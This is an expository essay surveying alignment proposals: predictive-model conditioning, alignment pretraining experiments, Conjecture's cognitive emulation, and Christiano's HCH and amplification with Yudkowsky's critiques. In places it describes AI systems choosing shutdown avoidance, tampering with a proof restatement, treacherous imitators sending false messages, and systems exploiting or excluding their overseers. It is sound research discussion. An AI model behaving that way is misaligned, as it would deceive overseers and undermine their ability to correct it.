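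For alignment advice, a training cutoff in the late 2010s would make more sense than one in 1913 or 1930. The training data would include some machine learning research and little text written by language models. It would still include plenty of speculation about dangerous AIs, and nothing about the systems the model's users were building.

Alternatively, developers could keep recent human writing and remove only what AIs wrote. Hubinger and colleagues hope the model might then learn that its data never includes AI text, even in a world full of AIs. A little leaked AI text would undermine this, and talkie's leaks suggest that perfect filtering is hard even when the rule is as simple as a cutoff date. A malign superintelligence could also persuade humans to write what it wanted, and their text would pass the filter.

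### What text about AIs does to a model

If these precautions fail and the model predicts an AI, it matters what kind of AI it predicts. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether this depends on how the training text portrays AIs. They trained four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens. One model got ordinary web text. Another got web text from which a list of blocked terms had been used to remove most discussion of AI, with about 9% of the main training data replaced. The other two got the ordinary text plus about 1% of synthetic documents, such as news articles and stories, in which AIs faced high-stakes choices and behaved badly for one model and well for the other.

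They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. The misaligned action always offered an advantage, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. The synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the scenarios. The other 1,503 came from a textbook and had no matching documents, so these tested whether the effect carried over to new situations. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices.

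| Training text | Situations covered by the documents | Textbook situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples had a much larger effect than removing discussion of AI, and the effect carried over to the textbook scenarios. Bad examples had a small effect that did not carry over. All four models then went through the same further training as chat assistants. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time and the model with good examples 9%. The model with bad examples now did better than the ordinary one, which is hard to explain if models simply copy whatever they read about AIs.

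The treatment also worked nearly as well when the good examples appeared only in the last 1% of training. Without the instruction, the assistant trained this way chose badly 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for one that saw good examples throughout. With the treatment, average scores on seven tests of general ability fell by 2 to 4 percentage points. However, Tice and colleagues had the resources to train each version only once, and choosing between two written options is much simpler than acting in the world.

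OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* gives reason for caution. In March 2026, its researchers trained one model on 230,000 of the same documents depicting good behavior, a second on documents depicting bad behavior, and a third on neither. Each was about the size of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. All three then had reasoning training, but no safety training. On the original multiple-choice questions, the models ranked in the expected order, with smaller gaps. On most tests of realistic conversation, the first two models scored similarly, at or above the third model's level. The three did not differ significantly on average across tasks in which they acted as agents.

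OpenAI had no good explanation for why the bad documents led to better behaviour on some tests. One guess was that any text about alignment failures makes it easier for later training to correct them. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also thinks later training affects a model's alignment much more than pretraining does.

Both experiments are less informative about an emulated researcher than about a chatbot. Tice's models before assistant training are the closest match, because the team would be using a predictive model, but their scenarios tested how an AI would behave. Neither experiment tested whether a model that starts writing as a human researcher will switch to writing as an AI when the request becomes too ambitious, which Hubinger and colleagues fear. Better text about AIs might make such a switch less harmful, but the answer still wouldn't be what the researcher would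 write. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports Hubinger's further worry, raised in 2025, that the problem may get far worse once models classify themselves as superhuman AIs, since the training text seems to portray those much more negatively.

### Predictions that alter what they predict

A forecast can also come true because people read it. Suppose a model predicts that a share price will fall, so its users sell and the price falls. The prediction was accurate, but a prediction that the price would rise might have been accurate too. Hubinger and colleagues use the term "fixed point" for an outcome like this, where the prediction leads to a world that matches it.

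A model can't learn from past data how to handle the influence of its own predictions, because they never influenced that data. It might ignore this influence, or it might choose the predictions most likely to make themselves true. In the second case, it would favour futures that are easy to predict, possibly including ones where humans are dead, since living humans are harder to predict. People would presumably refuse to bring about a future that looked terrible, but this would only favour predictions that look good to readers, who may be bad at judging a distant and complicated future.

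The proposed remedy is closely related to the counterfactual oracle, a 2017 idea associated with Armstrong, who co-wrote *Thinking inside the box*. Such an oracle predicts the answer that would be given if nobody read its output. Suppose the team promise to draw a random number from 1 to 100 each time they run the model, and to delete the output unread if the number is 1. They then ask what the researcher will write in April, given that the number was 1. In the world the model is predicting, nobody sees the output, so it cannot persuade her of anything or make itself come true.

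The random draw gives an ordinary reason for people to ignore the output. Without it, the model might treat a hidden AI controlling people as a more likely explanation than people choosing to ignore a powerful predictor. Assuming that the output is ignored makes some answers less useful. A share price forecast that assumes nobody trades on it is out of date as soon as somebody does. A judgement about whether a training method works is affected much less, because a flaw in the method doesn't depend on who reads about it.

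But Hubinger and colleagues are pessimistic about this remedy. The model might infer that a deceptive AI had tampered with the random number generator. Other AIs might also predict what the deleted output would have been and act on it, so the output would still influence the world. They therefore think the team would have to describe a world with no powerful AIs at all, not just no malign ones. If the model predicted only the past, its predictions couldn't cause their own outcomes, but they might still be skewed towards events that lead to the model's creation, because they would take its existence as given.

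A model with very open-ended ideas about its cameras might also infer that its data come from a simulation, and that whoever runs the simulation can change what happens next. The researchers found no prompt that would deal with this possibility, since anything in the prompt could happen in a simulation too. They think ruling it out would probably require tools for examining what the model has learned internally.

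### The "max human" limit

All these methods become less safe as the requested work becomes less likely to have come from people. Hubinger and colleagues therefore set an upper limit, "max human", which covers any task that a group of highly capable people could complete under perfect conditions in a reasonable time, such as five years. Careless prompting may stop being safe as soon as users ask for more than a typical human would produce. Careful conditioning is meant to raise the safe level towards max human. Above that limit, a prompt can't truthfully attribute the work to people, so asking for it practically guarantees that the model will predict what an AI would write.

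They also advise against asking for more than the model can do. An overambitious request makes the model more likely to predict what an AI would write, without improving the answer. To find the right level, users could write a series of prompts, each describing a less likely situation than the one before, and stop when the answers no longer improve. The team would start by asking for a competent colleague's review and work up towards one by the best specialist in the field, without jumping to a finished solution to alignment.

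This limit causes practical problems. If a problem needs step-by-step reasoning, the model has to predict a human's reasoning at every step, since a request for an excellent reasoner may lead it to predict an AI instead. It may also use capacity to predict a writer's formatting and choice of synonyms, which don't improve the advice. If a user asks the predicted researcher whether she is human, the accurate continuation is yes. Proposed fixes are to have a second model rewrite such answers or to predict a human who is pretending to be an AI, but the second option makes the situation stranger and therefore riskier.

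Hubinger and colleagues accept that the method stops working above max human because they don't expect one technique to align AI at every level of ability. They hope that the first language models able to transform the world will fall below this limit, and that people can use them to work out how to align later, more powerful models. This plan could fail even if max human is far above anything a person has achieved. As AIs write more of the world's best research, models trained on recent text should become more likely to attribute excellent work to an AI, even when a human could have done it. The level of ability at which requests stop being safe may therefore fall even as models become more capable.

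## Cognitive emulation, or building to known human limits

A careful prompt can ask a predictive model for human-level work, but it doesn't change what the model is able to do. In February 2023, Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, which they had helped found a year earlier, proposed limiting a system's abilities by design. They called such a system a CoEm, short for cognitive emulation. They wanted its builders to be able to predict and bound its abilities. They thought it would be far simpler to build than a directly aligned AI, though they didn't expect that people could leave it to run the world unsupervised.

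The obstacle is what Conjecture calls "Magic", meaning computation that works although nobody knows how. Most modern machine learning is Magic. Developers train a network with more computing power and find out afterwards what it can do. People were still discovering new abilities and failure modes in GPT-3 long after its release. The builders of such a system might not notice if its abilities became dangerous.

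### The properties of a CoEm

One of the five properties Conjecture requires of a cognitive emulation (CoEm) is that its builders can understand the pieces it is made of. This separates a CoEm from an uploaded brain. People who trust an upload trust the copying process, and the copy is as opaque as the original. The builders of a CoEm should be able to trust it because they understand the system itself.

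Some Magic will remain, but there must be little enough of it that the builders can still put bounds on what the system can do. Conjecture borrows an idea from the programming language Rust, which normally protects programs against memory errors. A programmer who has to work without that protection marks the section with the keyword "unsafe", so a reviewer knows where to look. The builders of a CoEm would likewise keep track of its opaque parts.

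They should also understand the system well enough to be sure that its behaviour and abilities won't suddenly change.

The system must stay roughly within the human range, and when it fails, it should fail as people do. Laws and institutions already cope with human mistakes, but they depend on limits to what a person can do. Conjecture's test of this property is to replace the people in any arrangement with CoEms and see whether the arrangement still behaves much as before. For example, if a CoEm replaces one of three researchers on a panel that reviews training methods, the panel should still catch about the same errors.

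Finally, a careful user should be able to point the system at many different tasks without it becoming dangerous. As evidence, Conjecture cites people's ability to take on varied goals. Speedrunners, who compete to finish video games quickly, put enormous effort into lowering an arbitrary number, and employees do all sorts of tasks for pay. Conjecture expects human-like reasoning to bring the same flexibility, and thinks designers can mostly leave out emotions, values and desires.

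That last expectation is hard to reconcile with the panel test. A reviewer may be honest partly because she cares about her reputation, or about the people a bad method would hurt. Conjecture itself says that laws take emotional and cultural constraints for granted. The comparison with employees is also weaker than it looks, because a salary can change what someone does at work without changing what she wants.

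Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023) roughly outlines how such a system would be built. Builders would assemble a library of human-level routines, supported by models trained for specific jobs, with a person in the loop and no autonomous agents or swarms. They would also avoid training one network to handle everything from input to action. Conjecture considers gradient descent, the standard way to adjust a network to reduce its errors, a great way to learn about the world. But if it produces the whole policy, the system's goals come from a process nobody understands. The design is therefore meant to help keep the advisor from having aims of its own, as well as to keep its abilities within human limits.

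### Limits from design and limits from data

A CoEm would give the team something like a competent colleague who follows a written procedure. It would not give them their researcher's own verdict, because it doesn't have to imitate any particular person.

A CoEm's capability limits would also be part of its design, so the team could read them before running it. An imitator's limits come from the researcher's recorded reviews. Nobody chose those limits or wrote them down, so the team can only estimate them by testing, and imitators sometimes outperform the people they learned from.

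People can read a CoEm's capability limits, so they can also change them. Deliberately raising one might take an edit to a single line of code, whereas raising an imitator's limit takes better data or another kind of training.

Designers also have to decide where the human range ends, which nobody knows exactly. People were bad at arithmetic until they had positional numerals, and then became much better at it with the same brains. A system with human reasoning and a new notation might improve as sharply without exceeding any limit its designers had set.

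### Reviewing a proof in small steps

Some of the parts of an alignment reviewer appear in Conjecture's later plans, though it has not published a design for one. *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI* (Leahy and Alfour, 2024) takes inspiration from Coq, a program for writing and checking mathematical proofs. Coq users write "tactics", instructions that attempt part of a proof. If a tactic fails, a single keyword can restore the proof to its earlier state. Leahy and Alfour wanted equally simple controls for programs that call on language models. They also hoped to turn the tricks that mathematicians mostly teach each other by word of mouth into reusable routines.

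Suppose the team has a 40-claim proof that its training method keeps a model honest. A reviewer built along these lines might look like this.

| Task | Component | Stated limit |
|---|---|---|
| Split the proof into numbered claims | Ordinary code | Copies text and writes none |
| Restate each claim in formal language | Small language model | Sees one claim and the definitions |
| Try to derive each claim from earlier ones | Proof checker | 20 listed techniques, one minute per claim |
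| Label each claim "follows" or "unsettled" | Ordinary code | No other output |

Leahy and Alfour identify three moments when a person can step in. The team could read the code before running it, watch it run and pause it, or review the record afterwards.

The limits restrict the reviewer in a way the team can understand. It can't find a derivation that no human would have thought of, because it has only the 20 techniques. But if claim 17 needs another technique, the reviewer will answer "unsettled", even if the researcher would have seen the step quickly.

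The weak point is the language model that restates the claims. Suppose claim 17 is that the method works on every model, but the formal version covers only the models in the training set. The checker proves the formal version and the code prints "follows", so the review is wrong even though every component stayed within its limit. Ordinary mistakes alone make this a serious problem. If each restatement has an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that all 40 are right is 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67%.

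A large general-purpose model in the same role would probably make fewer mistakes, but it would weaken the bound. Such a model has been trained on a great deal of text about AI and might infer the purpose of the whole proof from a single claim. The stated limit would not prevent this, because it only restricts what the model sees. If the model's goals favored approval of the method, it could secure that approval by altering one restatement. The team could guard against this by comparing all 40 restatements with the originals, but that is a large part of the work they wanted to hand over.

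A system can also be hard to understand even when people can read each of its parts. Leahy and Alfour admire Voyager, a system in which GPT-4 plays the video game Minecraft only by writing short programs, which later programs can reuse. People can read each program, but the library began with sensible skills, such as mining coal ore, and ended up with clutter, such as a second version of a program for mining exactly five coal ores. Leahy and Alfour regard keeping such a library coherent as the main problem in extending a system to more tasks.

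For the opaque models themselves, they propose "deliberate teaching", in which builders would add one piece of knowledge at a time, check how the model had absorbed it, and undo the change if it had unintended effects. A model that learns to program, for instance, shouldn't pick up human psychology from programmers' comments. Ideally, the builders would start from an "empty" language model that had learned patterns but no facts. Conjecture couldn't afford to train one, so it worked on further training of existing models. Leahy and Alfour admit that nobody can know everything such a model already contains and that reverse engineering it seems hopeless, so the parts Conjecture could use were still Magic when they wrote the roadmap.

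### Objections and replies

Conjecture withheld most technical details in 2023, saying that other developers were racing to build AI as powerful and general as possible. Readers asked for a single example of an experiment the programme would include. One reader said the proposal sounded like a wish, and another asked why anybody would hide a method for controlling powerful AI. Presumably the method would also have helped people build powerful AI. But without the details, outsiders could not judge whether the finished system's abilities would really be bounded.

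An amateur chess player raised a problem with Conjecture's favourite comparison, a program that is good at chess for human reasons. He looks only a few moves ahead, no further than he did as a beginner. Most of his skill is a sense of which moves look good, which he learned through practice and can't put into words. AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, already seemed to him to play the same way. Conjecture concedes that much human intuition is currently Magic. If expert judgement about alignment is similar, builders can either leave it out, which makes the advisor worse, or train an opaque network to supply it, which weakens the bound.

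Other critics doubted that understanding a system's present abilities would let anyone predict its later ones. Someone who fully understood a two-year-old's brain could say what the child can do today, but not necessarily what she will be able to do at 30. This matters less for an advisor that stops learning once it is built. But Conjecture's plans include systems that keep adding to a library of skills, so the builders would need to recheck the systems' limits as the library grows.

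Several readers pointed out that software can be copied and sped up. One CoEm working at human speed does little that a new hire couldn't, but a thousand of them running a thousand times faster would be a very different system. Conjecture's rule against swarms and its requirement that a person stay in the loop partly address this concern. These restrictions also limit how fast the work can go, but the 2023 proposal relied on CoEms "vastly accelerating" alignment research.

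Leahy acknowledged that someone might remove the limits. In the Future of Life Institute interview *Connor Leahy on AGI and Cognitive Emulation* (April 2023), he expected that making a CoEm superhuman would be as simple as changing some variables, and that people would then die. He aimed to make CoEms safe for a responsible user who followed an exact protocol. He would have worked closely with governments to keep the systems secure, and used the systems' economic output to pay others not to build more dangerous AI. The written proposal also says that CoEms don't solve misuse. They are meant to let careful people avoid a catastrophe that would otherwise be unavoidable.

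That would be a large improvement if it worked, but the safety case would depend partly on whether the builder is trustworthy. A team consulting somebody else's CoEm would need to know that nobody had loosened its limits, but a CoEm with its limits intact looks much like any other AI from the outside.

Another common worry was that CoEms would take too long to develop. Conjecture compared its slower path to Deep Blue, a chess program that took a lot of specialised human work and was far weaker than AlphaZero. Critics added that AI researchers had tried something similar before deep learning, with poor results, and that opaque systems would become dangerous long before a CoEm was ready. The roadmap's reply relies on a political assumption, that society will choose not to go straight for superintelligence. Without that choice, even a successful CoEm might arrive too late to be useful as an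 advisor.

### The roadmap and the end of Conjecture

By December 2024, cognitive emulation had become the last of five phases in Conjecture's broader plan for "cognitive software", meaning programs that carry out the kind of instructions an office might give an intern. The first four phases were an online platform called Tactics, a new programming language for working with language models, methods for covering more tasks, and deliberate teaching for harder ones. Leahy and Alfour wrote that Conjecture had done a fair amount of work on the last two phases and had made significant progress on teaching, but they gave no results. They left explaining what human cognition is and how to achieve it for "another day".

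The roadmap reports no test of boundedness, and Conjecture does not appear to have published one elsewhere. A fairly simple test could have had the builders state in advance what a system can't do, then had outsiders try to make it do those things. If the outsiders had failed, even with a small system, that would have been some evidence for the approach. Without such a test, the claim that a CoEm's abilities can be bounded rests on the argument for the design.

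In April 2025, the newest articles on Conjecture's website were tutorials from December 2024 on making a text game and a simple web app with Tactics. Leahy announced in March 2026 that the Conjecture project was drawing to a close. The closure doesn't settle whether a CoEm could work, since nobody outside the company ever saw or tested one. Leahy became US director of ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against the risk of extinction from superintelligence. In a 2026 episode of the Modern CTO podcast, *Confronting Plummeting Birth Rates & Banning Superintelligence with Connor Leahy*, he discussed why banning superintelligence outright might be the safest course.

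## Consulting many emulated people and using them as judges

Conjecture ruled out swarms of CoEms, but Paul Christiano has proposed schemes that depend on consulting many emulated people. He wants powerful AI systems to follow better judgement than one person can supply in an afternoon, so his schemes give emulated people far more time to think, or many copies of themselves to consult.

### A goal defined by centuries of thought

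The earliest of these schemes, Christiano's (2012) *A formalization of indirect normativity*, doesn't need anyone to run an emulation. It tries to make precise an approach that Nick Bostrom named indirect normativity. As EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* explains, designers using this approach don't write down an AI's values, but instead refer to something like what a rational agent would value under ideal conditions.

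A later blog post, *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), summarises his recipe. It starts with a mathematical model of one human brain and specifies an environment in which that brain would spend centuries thinking about what is good. The AI's goal is to maximise U, whatever utility function (a rule that scores outcomes by how good they are) the emulated person arrives at. This defines U without giving a way to compute it. The post compares U to the number of primes below 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰, which is definite although nobody can count that far. An AI would have to estimate U by reasoning about what the person would conclude.

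Christiano claimed that this was, to his knowledge, the first precise goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions. He did not consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI. His *Indirect decision theory* uses a similar definition, in which the value of a world is how good he would judge it after idealised reflection. He left open the possibility that people could hand the theory of rational choice to an AI as well.

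*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* objects that the technical choices in the recipe are ethical ones. Hungry people are less charitable and think less clearly, which is a reason to leave hunger out of the brain model. But people's concern for others partly depends on knowing what it is like to suffer, so a model that never feels hunger might care less about others. Somebody also has to choose which brain to model and how long it thinks. If these choices lead to a slightly wrong U, an AI that maximises it could produce a world very different from the one people wanted.

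Other readers worried that such a strange environment might twist the person's values. Nobody could check for this by comparing the emulation with the original, because no human has ever reflected for centuries. The same problem applies to any advisor that gets much more thinking time than its demonstrator had.

### A tree of short consultations

HCH replaces the centuries with many short sessions. Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH*, written in 2016 and republished in 2018, describes a man called Hugh who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers each question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of Hugh, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. Christiano called this the best way he knew to specify "a human's enlightened judgment" precisely.

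Any tree of consultations run in practice has to stop at some depth. *Capability amplification* (Christiano, 2016) gives an example in which a person asks a weak system whether table salt or table sugar is more soluble in water. The system can't answer that, but it can give the amount of each that dissolves in a litre, and the person compares the two. Suppose the helpers answering those two questions don't know the amounts either, so each has to ask two helpers of their own.

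| Level | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Top | Which is more soluble, salt or sugar? | Sugar, about 5.6 times |
| First | How much salt dissolves in a litre of water? | 360 grams |
| First | How much sugar dissolves in a litre of water? | 2 kilograms |
| Second | How much salt dissolves in 100 millilitres? | 36 grams |
| Second | How many 100-millilitre portions make a litre? | 10 |
| Second | How much sugar dissolves in 100 millilitres? | 200 grams |
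| Second | How many 100-millilitre portions make a litre? | 10 |

This takes seven calls. If everyone above the bottom level asks b sub-questions, and there are d levels below the top, the number of calls is

1 + b + b² + … + b^d = (b^(d+1) − 1) / (b − 1).

With ten sub-questions each, a tree of depth two takes 111 calls and a tree of depth six takes more than 1.1 million.

An endless tree has a logical problem as well as a practical one. A commenter on *Humans Consulting HCH* pointed out that more than one pattern of answers may satisfy the definition, and that some could be weird. For example, if Hugh always passed the question on unchanged and repeated the reply, any answer would satisfy the definition. In *Capability amplification*, Christiano instead builds the tree from the bottom up. He starts with a helper that does nothing, lets a person use it to make a slightly better helper, and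 repeats. Under some technical assumptions, the sequence settles on a single result very similar to HCH.

Each of these steps is an amplification. A person H, with a time limit and many calls to a system A, produces better answers than A could alone. Developers can then train a fast model to imitate the whole arrangement, a step called distillation, and use that model as the next A:

Aₙ₊₁ = Distil(Amplify(H, Aₙ)).

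This is iterated amplification, which *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) lists among the major contenders. It avoids most of the exponential growth in calls. If the first model imitates the person without help, and each round adds one level with ten sub-questions, six rounds produce an imitation of the million-call tree. Producing one training example takes only the person's own work and ten calls to the current model. However, errors can accumulate because each round imitates the previous round's imitation.

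The versions of HCH that people could build have limits too. In one, an algorithm predicts what a human would say after consulting that same algorithm. Christiano noted that this system can't be more capable than the underlying algorithm, and guessed that it would be less capable. He also expected that the more cautious the human is about what to ask and believe, the more likely the system is to reflect that person's interests, but the less it can do.

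### Emulated people as judges

Emulated people can also score proposals from another system, a use Christiano describes in *Human in the counterfactual loop*. Suppose an automated system buys assets under the rule "buy anything whose price should be higher tomorrow". The rule will sometimes lead to bad purchases, because buying the asset might be illegal or unethical, or somebody might freeze it. A human reviewer would catch many of these cases but couldn't keep up with the system.

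Christiano's solution is to predict the reviewer's judgements and consult her only rarely. Whenever the system needs feedback, it flips a coin that comes up heads with a small probability, say 0.001%. If the coin lands heads, the reviewer gets the relevant context and gives her judgement, possibly long after the decision. Whether or not it lands heads, the system predicts what she would say if it did, and acts on that prediction. A system that made a million decisions a day would consult her on about ten of them. Because she has so few cases, she can spend a long time on each, and a whole group or even a democracy could take her place.

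The probability can't fall to zero, because the reviewer needs practice and the predictor needs data. A good predictor might not need much, though. Anyone who has heard a person say "please be careful with those boxes" can guess what that person would think of a plan to drop the boxes.

Christiano argues that the predictor never needs superhuman ability, so good enough predictors will exist by the time AI is broadly human-level. If the predictor is strong, any failure of the system is either a prediction error or a mistake that a human overseer would also have made. The design doesn't stop a system from excluding its overseer. Designers still have to make that impossible or make sure the system has no motive to do it. In *Counterfactual Human Oversight*, Christiano sought support to study this design, and the Future of Life Institute's grant programme recommended $50,000.

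Predicted human judgement is now part of how developers train most large models. *The Human at the Console* traces RLHF from a 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues, through work on summarisation in 2020, to OpenAI's InstructGPT, and calls it today's mainstream method for aligning large models. The predictor in RLHF is a reward model, which learns from people's choices between pairs of answers. It gives each answer a score r, and developers usually train it so that the predicted probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B is

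1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If A scores two points higher than B, the model predicts that people will prefer A about 88% of the time. Developers can also use a model judge, a language model instructed to grade answers.

Both kinds of judge resemble Christiano's reviewer, but they often predict something less valuable. A rater may spend only a few minutes comparing two chatbot answers, whereas the team wants to know what their researcher would conclude after a week. A judge that agrees with raters almost perfectly could still make the same hasty mistakes.

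*Human in the counterfactual loop* suggests a more suitable test, which is to record the context of some decisions, have people deliberate about them at length, and see whether the AI or an unaided human better predicts the outcome. The team could ask the researcher for her first impression of 20 old proposals and then for a full review of each. If the judge's verdicts are closer to her full reviews than her first impressions are, there is a good case for using the judge when she is busy. The team should also find out how often a second expert agrees with her. If the two experts, both reviewing carefully, agree on only 70 proposals out of 100, a judge that agrees with her on 70 is doing about as well as a colleague.

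Even a judge that passes this test may be unreliable when another system searches for proposals it will accept. Suppose the judge wrongly approves 1% of bad proposals. If a system submits 100 bad ones and the errors are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one is approved. A system that learned what the judge tends to approve would need fewer attempts.

### Good people and a bad result

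In *Prize for probable problems*, Christiano offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed. Eliezer Yudkowsky raised several objections in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published with Christiano's replies.

Yudkowsky argues that an arrangement of well-meaning people won't necessarily produce good results. He borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher John Searle, in which a man who knows no Chinese produces fluent answers in Chinese by following written rules for handling symbols. If one of those answers is a restaurant order, the man's own taste in food has no effect on it. Similarly, the helper who counted 100-millilitre portions can't know whether the number will go to a cook or a poisoner. If a huge tree of emulated people carries out a plan that none of them understands,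 their good intentions give them no reason to stop it.

Christiano replied that systems become dangerous because something in them optimises for the wrong thing. He wants to start with weak agents that don't do this, combine them in a way that adds ability without adding harmful optimisation, and repeat. He said he didn't rely on good parts making a good whole, and he agreed that well-meaning agents could together carry out a harmful search, in which case amplification would have failed.

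This reply requires whoever designs the tree to have rules about what each person may ask and do, and some way of knowing that the rules prevent harmful searches. Rules strict enough to be convincing might also stop the tree from solving hard problems.

### Thoughts that may not divide

Other questions may not divide as neatly as the salt question. Yudkowsky asks how people who know only arithmetic, and who each work for one day, could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a mathematical method once used to train neural networks. Each person might learn algebra by evening, but none would get as far as calculus. He doesn't see how they could invent the method together unless they were running a smarter program step by step without understanding it.

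The one-day limit exists because imitators need many examples of people at work as training data, and recording enough month-long sessions would be much harder. Longer sessions are therefore harder to imitate accurately, but they make the emulated people more useful. Yudkowsky thought a civilisation of long-lived Christianos would have less of a problem.

Christiano had already described a similar difficulty in *Capability amplification*. Suppose people who have never encountered calculus have to write a very good textbook on general relativity, and each works for only a day. Possibly none of them could understand the subject in that time. They would have to write correct sentences about relativity without any of them knowing what the sentences meant. Christiano said this sounded like a hard problem.

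He calls such a barrier an obstruction, meaning a division of all possible systems into a weaker and a stronger group where amplification never gets from the weaker to the stronger. He describes a case where one is easy to prove, in which a person's brain contains a random rule that turns any string of bits into a 0 or a 1. The only way to learn the result for a string is to read it to the person at one bit per second. If a session lasts N seconds, no number of sessions will reveal the result for a string longer than N bits. Expert judgement might be similar, if it depends on keeping hundreds of details in mind at once.

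Christiano, by contrast, thinks that even people with only a short time will eventually converge on good enough answers to the questions that matter. Supporters of HCH sometimes treat a large enough tree as equivalent to one person thinking for a very long time. One suggested that 2¹⁰⁰ copies of a business owner might draft a contract as well as an owner who was already an expert. A critic saw no reason to expect this. The comparison seems to overlook memory, because a person who thinks for a year remembers what she learned along the way, while each new helper knows only what somebody writes down for them.

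### Imperfect copies of copies

All this assumes that the emulated people behave like the originals. Yudkowsky was most interested in exact imitation because it would avoid a basic problem with reward training. If developers reward a system for writing programs that solve a Rubik's Cube, they can easily check that a program solves the cube, but not that it does nothing else, such as use the computer's memory to send mobile phone signals. An exact imitation of a trustworthy programmer would add a hidden function only if the programmer would.

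An inexact copy's share of this protection depends on the kind of error. Yudkowsky considers a copy fairly safe if it is just like Christiano but five IQ points less intelligent. If the copy is merely one that people can't tell from a human, he thinks it offers no protection against anything people can't detect. He also thinks imitating someone exactly is harder than outperforming them. For example, a program whose play a scholar would mistake for that of the Go master Shusaku would be harder to build than one that could beat him.

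Ordinary errors add up in a tree, as they would across the proof reviewer's 40 restated claims. With 111 independent calls, each 99% reliable, the chance that all are right is about a third. Taking the majority answer of three copies on each question would raise this to about 97%, but only if their errors were independent. Three emulations of the same researcher have the same blind spots, so they will often make the same mistake.

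Deliberate errors would be worse. Yudkowsky imagines a tree that sends a quadrillion messages, a billion of which offer an opportunity to corrupt the result. If a treacherous imitator sends a false message with a one-in-a-million probability at each opportunity, it would send about 1,000 false messages. Comparing its predictions with what real people write would expose it only slowly. He estimates that weeding out such imitators from a million candidates would take 14 million comparisons, each requiring a person to think for a day, or about 38,000 years of human work in total.

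Christiano's best guess was that a cleverer method would need only a fixed number of comparisons for each bad imitator, but he had become pessimistic about choosing among large numbers of imitators. He also agreed that nobody could rely on perfect imitation, and said that his approach didn't. A slightly smarter overseer would examine each new model, with some access to its internal workings, and developers would look for situations where it might behave badly. He wanted models that could make plenty of mistakes without becoming dangerous.

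These checks can't slow the AI down too much. Yudkowsky would have accepted a method that made the AI 20 times slower, but not one that made it a million times slower. Christiano thought that even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly make the plan fail, because less careful developers would get ahead.

In a later online discussion, Hubinger made a related distinction between a model trained to imitate a person, Bob, and actual copies of him. If the developer knows only that the model seems to behave like Bob, Hubinger thinks it is clearly unsafe to amplify and probably unsafe even to train, because it may well contain a learned optimiser with a goal of its own. But if the real Bob could consult copies of himself, Hubinger thinks the result would very likely be both safe and superhuman. An argument that HCH is safe is therefore an argument about real people, and it applies to a trained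 model only if the developer has separate evidence about the model's goals.

### Testing whether questions divide

Christiano proposed testing Yudkowsky's doubts about dividing thought by experiment. Inventing new algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of 2018, so he asked for simple tasks on which the two expected different results. In *Capability amplification*, he had suggested starting with humans who each work for an hour, and giving them ideas slightly too complicated for any one of them to understand.

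In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei turned iterated amplification into a training method. It builds a training signal for hard problems by combining solutions to easier ones, so nobody has to demonstrate or judge the full solution. They tried it on algorithmic problems, which suit the method because programmers already know how to break them into steps. Their success shows that a model can learn from its own answers to smaller questions, but it gives little evidence about whether an alignment researcher's judgement can be broken into steps in the same way.

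After GPT-3 appeared, Christiano thought progress in language models had made Yudkowsky's doubts about imitation look much less plausible. He thought inexact imitations of people would probably do useful work, and show ordinary good sense about what one ought to do, well before they became dangerous. He was less sure that they would keep these qualities when many worked together. A sceptic in the same discussion doubted that harmless reasoners could divide up the work of reaching a new mathematical insight without the whole group becoming dangerous. He thought there was little evidence either way.

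Models have since become much better at long, complicated programming jobs, which they often divide into smaller tasks. That doesn't settle the dispute, because the model that divides the job may be able to understand all of it by itself. A direct test would use helpers who can't solve the problem alone, show each only a small piece, and compare their answer with that of a single helper who had the same total time. If the divided group did as well on problems like the relativity textbook, Yudkowsky's objection would be much weaker.

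### A ceiling that covers only the parts

If the team builds a tree of emulated researchers and it finds a flaw in their training method that no human could have found, the tree has exceeded human ability, as Christiano intends. He writes in *Capability amplification* that people want powerful AI to improve on human abilities and judgement, not just imitate them.

The ceiling still applies to each emulated researcher, so a person of similar ability should be able to follow any single message in the tree. The team can also give the real researcher one of the sub-questions and see whether she answers it as her emulation did. But the team can check only a tiny share of a million messages, and a harmful plan could be spread over messages that each look harmless.

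Iterated amplification weakens even this protection. Each round trains a new model to imitate an entire tree, and that model supplies the helpers for the next round. If the first round succeeds, the helpers in the second round are already more capable than the person consulting them.

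## The case against taking humans as the model

Amplification depends on the judgement of the people in the tree, and every simpler design depends on that of the one person it copies. Some critics expect this judgement to fail more often than people's records suggest, because those records come from circumstances very different from an AI advisor's.

### People outside familiar circumstances

Wei Dai calls these failures human safety problems. In *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* (2018), he notes that machine learning systems tend to go wrong on inputs unlike their training data and on inputs designed to fool them. He sees no reason to think human values are any different. The wiki page *Human safety problem* includes a blunter version, in which a human is a badly designed AI that has passed safety tests on only a very narrow range of inputs.

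Ordinary life doesn't prepare people for the moral questions in Dai's example, in which someone finds that a computer game has accidentally evolved creatures that seem sentient. May the player shut the game down? Does it matter whether she saves it first, whether she means to resume it, or whether identical creatures are running on other computers? Refusing to shut anything down isn't a safe default, because it could waste resources that would do more good elsewhere.

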